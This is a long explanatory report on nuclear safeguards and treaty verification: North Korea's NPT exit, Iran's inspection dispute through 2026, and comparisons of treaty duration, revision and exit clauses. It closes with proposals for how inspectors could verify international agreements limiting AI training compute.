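In March 1993, North Korea first gave notice that it would leave the NPT, after the IAEA requested a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. It suspended the notice one day before the three-month waiting period ended. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze plutonium production at Yongbyon, and inspectors stayed there to monitor the frozen plants and about 8,000 spent fuel rods.

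That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, because only one day of the 1993 notice was left. Later that year it said it had extracted the plutonium from the rods.

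Critics replied that North Korea could not revive a suspended notice in this way and had to give a new three months' notice. Even on that reading, the notice would have run out in April 2003. The more important question was whether a country that had broken its safeguards agreement could escape the consequences by leaving the treaty. Members have never agreed on an answer, and they avoided the issue at their meetings by having the chair keep North Korea's nameplate.

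Inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor a new shutdown at Yongbyon, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. Only 19 months later, in November 2010, it showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in a building that had been part of a fuel factory.

Since 2009 the agency has watched North Korea from outside, mainly with satellite images. These can show steam, vehicles and new buildings, but not how many centrifuges are running inside a building or where the enriched uranium goes.

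### Iran accepts extra monitoring, then withdraws it

Iran has stayed in the NPT, and its safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974, but the amount of monitoring it accepts beyond that agreement has changed. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. In December 2003 Iran signed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and applied it without ratifying it. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, when the Board of Governors reported the country to the Security Council.

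The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Iran began applying the protocol again in January 2016 and also let inspectors monitor the workshops where it made and assembled centrifuges. Ordinary safeguards do not cover these workshops. The added access let inspectors count the centrifuges before Iran installed them, the number missing from the example above. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of the protocol and the deal's monitoring at €10.4 million a year, of which donors covered €4.6 million. The total is about 6 percent of what the agency spends on safeguards worldwide.

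But the extra access depended on a political bargain. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol and closed the workshops to inspectors. It also stopped applying the 1992 rule on early reports about new nuclear plants. Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that refuses to apply this rule, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

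Iran at first let the agency's cameras keep running but withheld the recordings, promising to release them if the United States lifted sanctions. In principle, inspectors could have watched the recordings later and closed the gap. The plan broke down at Karaj, a workshop for centrifuge parts. After sabotage there in June 2021, Iran removed the cameras and refused for months to let the agency replace them. In November 2021, Grossi said this was "seriously affecting" the agency's ability to restore continuity of knowledge (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, judged that inspectors had become less able to detect Iran diverting equipment or material to secret sites.

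In June 2022 the Board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared places, and Iran responded by removing 27 cameras. Even after a full return to the deal, inspectors would have had no footage from the period when those cameras were gone.

Inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants, where they measured the uranium and counted the installed centrifuges, but they did not know how many more Iran had made. If Iran built 100 uncounted centrifuges a month between February 2021 and June 2025, it would have had about 5,200 of them. For comparison, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the strikes of June 2025 knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, as reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Centrifuges still in storage may have survived.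 The institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) lists the number that Iran built but never installed among the questions inspectors still have to answer.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The same day Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but had to cancel because Israel began bombing Iran that day. They have never seen the plant, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

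The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. The agency then used Iran's last reports, its own earlier measurements and the plants' operating records to estimate that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began. The most sensitive part was 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg.

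The 440.9 kg contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. The uranium probably survived the strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan.

Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to account for all the material. If they dug out the tunnels and found 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain almost exactly one significant quantity. It could be under rubble, it could have leaked as gas from a broken cylinder, or someone could have removed it before the inspectors came.

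Iran enacted a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and inspectors began returning to undamaged sites. Later that month, six Security Council resolutions against Iran took effect again under a clause of the 2015 deal that Britain, France and Germany had triggered in August. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the return of UN sanctions led Iran to renounce the Cairo agreement. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information.

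Iran, Russia and China say the six resolutions are no longer valid and that the UN's endorsement of the 2015 deal expired in October 2025. Western governments say the resolutions are back in force. Either way, the deal's monitoring arrangements are over, and inspectors' only basis for access is the 1974 agreement.

### What inspectors could visit in 2026

Early in 2026, commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva in February. Two days after the second, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped all its inspections there.

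The agency lists 22 declared facilities in Iran, plus one smaller location. The table shows inspectors' access to them up to November 2026, as described by the agency and news reports.

| Declared facilities | Number | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with nuclear material hit in June 2025 | 7 | None since the strikes |
| Khondab research reactor, hit while under construction | 1 | None since May 2025 |
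| Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant | 1 | Never inspected |
| Bushehr power plant, three units | 3 | Visits in June and September 2026 |
| Other undamaged facilities | 10 | Some visits in 2025, none since the war began |

Accounts of the visits to undamaged sites differ. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited only Bushehr since June 2025. But Grossi told the Board in November 2025 that they had inspected many undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). His account is more reliable, since these were his own inspectors. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, says that Iran kept Bushehr open to inspectors because Russia, which supplies the plant's fuel, insisted.

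On 7 September 2026 Grossi told the Board that the agency had received no information about Iran's declared facilities in the previous three months and had not visited any of them. The Board then reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

The agency's statute requires the Board to report any breach it finds. The Board had put this off at five meetings in a row to give diplomacy more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the four countries that proposed the referral. The repeated delays gave Iran no added reason to cooperate, though they were understandable while talks were possible. The Security Council met on 27 October. Many saw the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

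In its November report, the agency described only one inspection since the previous report, the September visit to Bushehr. It said it was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected Isfahan plant and encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors back. Grossi said Iran now linked their return to a wider agreement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). By early December the agency had not verified the highly enriched uranium for almost 18 months.

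### Whether Iran can refuse inspectors while under threat

Iran argues that it is unable to carry out its duties and has not suspended them. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, relied on two rules of treaty law, one for events that make a duty impossible to perform and one for a fundamental change of circumstances. Russia also used the second rule to justify suspending New START. Najafi pointed out that the IAEA had stopped work first and withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. He also said that an Islamabad memorandum with the United States in June 2026 had lasted only about three weeks before American attacks resumed.

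Britain, France, Germany and the United States reply that safeguards duties "are not negotiable" and that nobody can suspend them under any circumstances. Speaking on their behalf in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) added that the agency sees no technical or nuclear safety reason why inspectors could not return now. Grossi took the same legal view in September 2025, two months after Iran enacted its law, when he insisted that the safeguards agreement remained in force (UN News, 2025). He has also pointed to Ukraine, where inspectors have kept working in what he considers a worse war zone.

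The claim that inspections were impossible was convincing during the attacks, but it is much weaker for the months between them and for the ten undamaged facilities outside Bushehr. Inspectors went to Bushehr in June 2026 even though attacks that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Iran could also have sent written reports on its uranium without admitting inspectors. The agency offered to examine the design of the uninspected Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, but Iran did not accept.

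Iran's better argument is about security. In a letter of February 2026 it said normal safeguards would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". A report on the location of the 440.9 kg would be very useful to a country planning to bomb it. The comparison with Ukraine does not answer this objection, because Ukraine wants the inspectors there, while Iran suspects them of helping its enemies. The safeguards agreement still requires the report, but a government that expects another attack may decide breaking the agreement is safer.

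### Whether inspections helped attackers choose targets

Iran alleges that the agency would pass confidential information to the countries that attacked Iran, and that the agency's reports gave those countries an excuse to attack. Press TV's *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, claims that unfounded agency warnings came before each round of attacks.

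There is no public proof that inspectors leaked targets. The attackers hardly needed a leak for the main plants, since Natanz and Fordow had been publicly known for years and Israel had stolen a large part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. Inspectors could not have revealed the exact location of the new Isfahan plant because they didn't know it. However, the agency's regular reports to the Board, which includes the United States, listed Iran's facilities and its amounts of enriched uranium. An attacker could use this information even if no inspector leaked anything.

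The fear of spying also has a precedent in Iraq, where American intelligence used a UN inspection commission, separate from the IAEA, to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications in the 1990s. The United States bombed Iraq in December 1998, and the commission's inspectors never returned.

On the second accusation, the Board's finding that Iran was in breach cannot have caused Israel's attack the next day, because a campaign of that size takes far longer to prepare. But the finding may have made the attack easier to defend in public. The agency also has a duty to report what it finds. If it stayed silent whenever a government might misuse a report, its inspections would lose most of their value.

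*Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* argues that a state in Iran's position should answer the agency's questions openly, since accusing the agency only increases suspicion. This is good advice for a country that expects a fair hearing, but it is harder for Iran to follow now that its declared plants have been bombed. A recent American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme has given Iran another reason to worry about confidentiality.

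Other governments may conclude that inspections make a country easier to attack. North Korea expelled its inspectors and built nuclear weapons, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites. But secrecy has not reliably protected countries. In 2007 Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor that inspectors had never visited. North Korea could also threaten Seoul with artillery long before it had a bomb, so deterrence may explain why it wasn't attacked better than the lack of inspections does.

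Iran, Russia and China want an end to the attacks and threats, and credible assurances against new ones, before inspections fully resume. The agency cannot provide such assurances. Its General Conference has declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, and Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that an attack on any facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo" (IAEA, 2026), but neither statement stopped the bombing.

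Under a 1988 agreement, India and Pakistan promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January they exchange lists of the facilities covered. Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to declare its facilities and report losses of nuclear material without delay, but it doesn't include a promise by other countries not to attack those facilities.

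## How rules on duration, revision and exit have worked across treaties

Inspectors might have stayed in Iran if other countries had promised not to attack its nuclear plants, and New START might have stayed in force with a second extension. One treaty's history cannot show whether either would have worked, so researchers have compared clauses across many treaties. Their studies explain fairly well why governments choose particular clauses, but provide much less evidence on whether those clauses keep inspectors at work. The treaties on the ozone layer and chemical weapons, which included plans for their own renewal, provide better evidence on that.

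### Why governments sign treaties that end

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argues that a government may accept a fixed-term treaty when it would refuse one with no end date. Her *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models governments that do not know, when they sign, which of them will gain most. A fixed term followed by renegotiation limits how much a government can lose if the treaty turns out to favor others.

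Suppose a treaty is worth 10 a year to two countries together, but one will turn out to get 8 and the other 2. Over 20 years, the country getting 2 receives 60 less than an even share. If the treaty instead lasts five years and the two then renegotiate an even split, that country loses only 15, plus the cost of the talks. But if the gains also vary from year to year for unrelated reasons, five years of results may not show whether the treaty or bad luck caused the low returns. Koremenos calls this variation "noise", and it makes renegotiation less useful.

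The 1962 International Coffee Agreement gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to expand. A limited term settled the dispute, and governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent over the series of agreements. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) cites this case and concludes that researchers should not count each expiry as a failure, because the cooperation outlived any single agreement.

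She also tested the theory on two random samples of treaties registered with the United Nations. In the first, of 146 treaties, two-thirds had a fixed term. The share ranged from nearly 80 percent of economic agreements to 44 percent of human rights agreements. For the second, of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, one group of coders judged how uncertain the parties' gains were and another recorded the clauses, so that neither judgement would influence the other. Agreements with more uncertain gains were more likely to have an end date. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 70 percent of the sample allowed withdrawal, and that only 13 of the 234 had no fixed term, withdrawal clause or escape clause (a right to set duties aside temporarily).

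A fixed term may also make a treaty easier to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found, again in a random sample, that talks took twice as long when the agreement had no end date. But governments may choose short terms for simple subjects, which would be quick to negotiate anyway.

These samples include only treaties that governments concluded, so they exclude any talks that failed because one side insisted on a permanent treaty. They also record what the clauses provide for, not whether inspectors could still do their work 20 years later.

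Koremenos's theory assumes that governments will want a new deal when the old one ends. New START had the features she recommends for an uncertain subject, but its two parties let it expire while they still had thousands of nuclear weapons between them. Learning can end cooperation as well as improve it. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models an agreement that any party can leave at any time, where each party learns only gradually whether the agreement favours it. In the model, a party leaves when it becomes convinced that it is losing from the agreement.

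### How often governments leave, and with how much warning

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied withdrawal clauses in a random sample of 142 treaties. Sixty percent had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Koremenos and Nau expected longer notice periods where each party is tempted to cheat while the others comply, since notice gives the others time to react. They also expected treaties to forbid withdrawal for the first few years where governments worry that they or their successors will change their minds. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that the sample supported both expectations, but he cautions that most of the treaties had only two parties, so the results may not hold for treaties with many parties.

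For *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the law professor Laurence Helfer counted how often governments leave treaties, using notices of withdrawal from the treaty offices of the United Nations and other organisations. He found 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 on, exits averaged about one every ten days. Yet they were concentrated in a few treaties, and only 191 of the 5,416 concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent, had lost even one member.

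By 2004, 14 percent of the treaties from 1945 to 1949 had lost a member, a far higher share than among recent treaties. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a "shelf life". The figures are weak evidence for this, because a treaty from 1947 had had 57 years to lose a member and one from 2002 had had only two.

Helfer left out treaties between two states, because his data on them were less reliable and one exit ends such a treaty. His figures therefore do not cover most arms control treaties between the United States and Russia. A count of exits would also miss suspensions and lapses. It would miss New START, for example, because the treaty expired without either side withdrawing.

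His case histories are more useful for monitoring bodies that depend on a few large funders. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1970s and 1980s, withdrawing its funding. It rejoined after they had changed in ways it wanted. General treaty law usually bars a state from leaving a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, but this does not reliably prevent states from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no such clause. It returned within a few years, and both sides treated the episode as a temporary absence.

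### Monitoring that reveals too much

Many potential arms treaties are never agreed, so the question of withdrawal never arises. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to reassure the other side but not enough to help it attack.

Suppose country A must see at least six of country B's ten missile bases to be confident that B is complying, but A would know enough to plan a surprise strike after seeing five. B will allow no more than four visits, so the two cannot agree, even if both would be better off with fewer missiles. Making each visit less revealing can help. New START, for example, let the inspected country cover its warheads while inspectors counted them.

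The evidence for this idea comes from three cases: Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Although there are only three, they matter because these rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. But the researchers chose the cases themselves, and talks between rivals fail for many reasons. It is hard to show that fear of inspectors was decisive, especially where governments never began to talk.

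The theory is mainly about whether states sign, but the balance can also change later, as it did for Iran after two countries bombed its plants. Of the clauses in the studies above, only those that let a state leave deal with that change.

### The clauses side by side

The table compares eight treaties. "Extraordinary events" refers to exit clauses like New START's, which require a threat to a party's supreme interests.

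| Treaty | Term | Grounds for leaving and notice | Regular reviews | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 15 years, renewable | Extraordinary events, 6 months | None | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 10 years, one extension of up to 5 | Extraordinary events, 3 months | None | Expired in 2026 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, 6 months | Every 5 years | Ended when the US left in 2002 |
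| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 25 years, then unlimited | Extraordinary events, 3 months | Every 5 years | In force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, 3 months | About every 5 years | In force, but has never had inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, 90 days | About every 5 years | In force |
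| Open Skies | Unlimited | No reason needed, 6 months | Every 5 years | In force without the US and Russia |
| Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | No reason needed, 1 year | Expert assessments at least every 4 years | In force; nobody has left |

A treaty with an unlimited term can still end. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, had no end date, yet a single notice from the United States ended it. The "extraordinary events" condition is also weak. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) notes that such clauses generally let the departing state judge for itself whether the events have happened.

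The short notice periods in arms treaties are harder to explain, because Koremenos and Nau's theory predicts long notice where the temptation to cheat is strong, as it is in arms control. Across treaties in general, six or twelve months is most common. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calculates that even four months is shorter than the notice in nearly three-quarters of the agreements in their sample that have such a clause. Governments probably accept short notice in arms treaties so that they can respond quickly to a new threat. But it leaves inspectors little time to record what the departing state has. At New START's rate of ten base inspections a year, three months' notice would have allowed two or three.

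Longer notice does not save a treaty that a major party no longer wants. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships. The other powers used the time to negotiate a replacement in London, but Japan walked out and the limits on its fleet lapsed.

Finke also surveyed eight sets of treaty rules and found none with conditions for ending the treaty because it had succeeded. Negotiators can agree more easily on an end date or a right to leave than on what counts as success.

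### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's permanent extension

American and Soviet drafts of the NPT had no end date. Italy and other non-nuclear countries did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever under an untested treaty. The compromise was a 25-year term, after which a conference would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. The decision needed only a majority of the parties.

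On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the NPT indefinitely. It did so without a vote because a majority plainly supported the extension. To win over doubters, the parties agreed to strengthen their five-yearly reviews, adopted principles on disarmament, and called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Since comprehensive safeguards agreements last as long as a state stays in the NPT, the decision also removed the end date from most of the IAEA's inspections.

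The non-nuclear countries gave up leverage in return. If they had extended the treaty for another 25 years, they could have threatened in 2020 to let it end unless the nuclear powers disarmed faster. Many of them have been dissatisfied with the pace of disarmament since 1995, and the reviews are now their main chance to press for more within the treaty.

The reviews have been a poor substitute, because they cannot change the treaty's text and in practice work by consensus. The latest, which lasted four weeks, ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had offered four versions, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The last draft, which Kimball (2026) describes as "very modest" in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, would have reaffirmed support for the treaty and the decisions of 1995,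 2000 and 2010. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty* (2026), it was blocked by a dispute between the United States and Iran, apparently over passages on Iran's nuclear programme that the United States wanted to include.

The 2026 review failed, as the 2015 and 2022 reviews had, and Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three had never failed in a row before. The treaty and its inspections still continued the next day, thanks to the 1995 decision. Two countries could have ended the treaty if the 2026 conference had needed consensus to extend it, though they probably could not have under the majority rule of 1995.

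### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its own rules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It first required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production and use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

A procedure called adjustment let them act this quickly. A party proposes a tighter limit at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries present. Six months after formal notice, the new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus.

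Adjustment works only for chemicals the protocol already covers. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties used both methods at their London meeting in June 1990. The adjustments bound all parties from March 1991, while the amendment took effect in August 1992 and only for parties that had ratified it by then.

Three standing panels advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and costs. The protocol requires a new assessment at least every four years, so the parties regularly consider whether the limits are still right, without needing a scandal to prompt them. Every three years, the technology panel also estimates how much money developing countries will need to replace the banned chemicals, and the parties then refill a fund that helps to pay for this. They agreed on $240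 million for 1991 to 1993 and $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Governments still bargain over the sum, and some have fallen behind on payments, but they start from an estimate of the work to be done, whereas the IAEA's members usually start from last year's budget.

Monitoring is a weaker part of the protocol. Governments report their own production and trade, and there are no international inspectors. In 2018, American scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan that happened to be downwind. China cracked down, and emissions fell again. Much of the world had no station close enough to trace a similar leak, so it was not always possible to check compliance with the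 protocol's limits, even though they were tight and up to date.

### Chemical weapons inspections after the stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the treaty names it. Separate lists determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors may check. If the lists omit a new toxic chemical, monitoring is weaker, but using that chemical as a weapon is still banned.

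Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an ordinary amendment requires a special conference, where any member can block it by voting against it. Technical changes to the lists of chemicals and the inspection rules follow a simpler route. The director general of the OPCW, the treaty's organisation, evaluates the proposal, and the 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation. If no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the conference of all members decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally binds everyone 180 days after members are notified.

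Members first used this route to change the lists of chemicals after a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-designed nerve agents that were not on the lists. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of these agents, and Russia made its own proposal. The conference approved additions from both proposals in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020.

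That was 27 months after the attack, which is fast for arms control. But a Soviet chemist had revealed the Novichok programme in the early 1990s, before the treaty was in force. The lists stayed out of date for more than 20 years because nobody was willing to use the quick procedure for changing them, partly because governments did not want to draw attention to the chemicals.

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons declared worldwide. Watching this destruction had been the inspectors' largest task for most of the treaty's life. They now spend more of their effort on civilian chemical plants, on weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War, and on Syria, where the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 opened up more than 100 suspected sites.

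The inspectors could move to this work because their rights had no end date, unlike those of the INF Treaty's inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years, and the IAEA's special inspections also fell into disuse.

### Whether the clauses or the subjects made the difference

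Governments may well write flexible clauses where they already expect to agree, in which case treaties with such clauses would last longer even if the clauses had no effect. The ozone treaty, for example, dealt with an easier subject than nuclear arms. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop. Substitutes were being developed, and no country needed CFCs to survive. Most governments had also given up on chemical weapons as a serious means of fighting each other before they banned them.

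One way to avoid this problem is to compare subjects under the same clause. Methyl bromide, a pesticide, came under the same adjustment procedure as CFCs, and the parties used that procedure to set a 2005 phase-out deadline for industrial countries. But the procedure did not make the chemical easier to replace. Strawberry growers and others lacked good substitutes, and the United States went on obtaining exemptions for more than a decade.

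The reverse comparison keeps the subject the same and changes the clause. The London meeting of 1990 comes close, because the same governments dealt with similar chemicals on the same day. The adjustments took effect about 17 months before the amendment and applied to every party. HFCs, which replaced CFCs but turned out to warm the climate, also needed an amendment, which the parties agreed on in 2016 and the United States did not ratify until 2022. Here the clause does seem to have changed the timing by years, although HFCs also raised harder questions about cost.

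A revision clause can save years when most parties want a change, and a majority rule can stop a few parties from blocking it, but neither gives a government a reason to stay in the treaty. The United States and Russia did not renew New START's limits, though they could have done so without any clause, simply by exchanging promises.

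## 2023–2026: Proposals for monitoring AI agreements and how fast their tools would age

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI, but no treaty gives either country a right to inspect the other's chips, data centres or models. Researchers have still described what inspectors could check under such a treaty, in enough detail to estimate which checks would be the first to stop working or stop measuring what matters.

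### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the talks left out American controls on chip exports. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had also held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations that month (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

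Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese text said "in November". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

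Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

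Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The next day, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

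By early December neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, so the presidents' meeting may have been the November exchange. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel resembles New START's notifications, but without the inspections that checked them. Each government will decide which incidents are serious enough to report. If an American company loses control of a model for a day and Washington doesn't report it, China can learn of it only from spies or the press. The military pledge would be even harder to verify. An inspector in a command post could see an officer approve a strike, but not whether the officer had thought about it or just accepted the software's recommendation.

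### What inspectors would check

The strictest of the main proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to delay the development of AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computing anyone can use to train a model.

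The agreement would set its limits in FLOP, the number of basic calculations in a training run. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The parties could change these thresholds later. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would first have to find the world's existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. It would track new chips from the factory and keep large groups of them in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

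If an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, about half its top speed, sixteen of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years. Someone with an unmonitored cluster this size could therefore easily evade the approval rule, but would need years to break the ban.

The agreement would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or monitoring harder. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only approved methods. A new method would be a sign of forbidden research, much as a particle of highly enriched uranium on an inspector's cloth is of undeclared enrichment.

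Baker and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on verification, do not tie their methods to a ban. Governments could also use them to verify, for example, that a company tested a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. They describe six "layers" of verification:

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what the chips do | Neither side may trust the supplier |
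| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate how much computing a site has done | Needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | People may lie successfully |
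| National intelligence | Search for violations of any kind | Others cannot easily check the findings |

Suppose a data centre declares that it spent March training one model. Inspectors pick part of that training and repeat it on their own computers. If they get the same result, the company probably did that part as declared. They then use the power meters to estimate all the computing the site did in March. If the declared training accounts for only 80 percent of it, the company has to explain the rest.

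Some of this equipment does not exist yet. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. This would let an agreement start sooner, but governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most valuable facilities.

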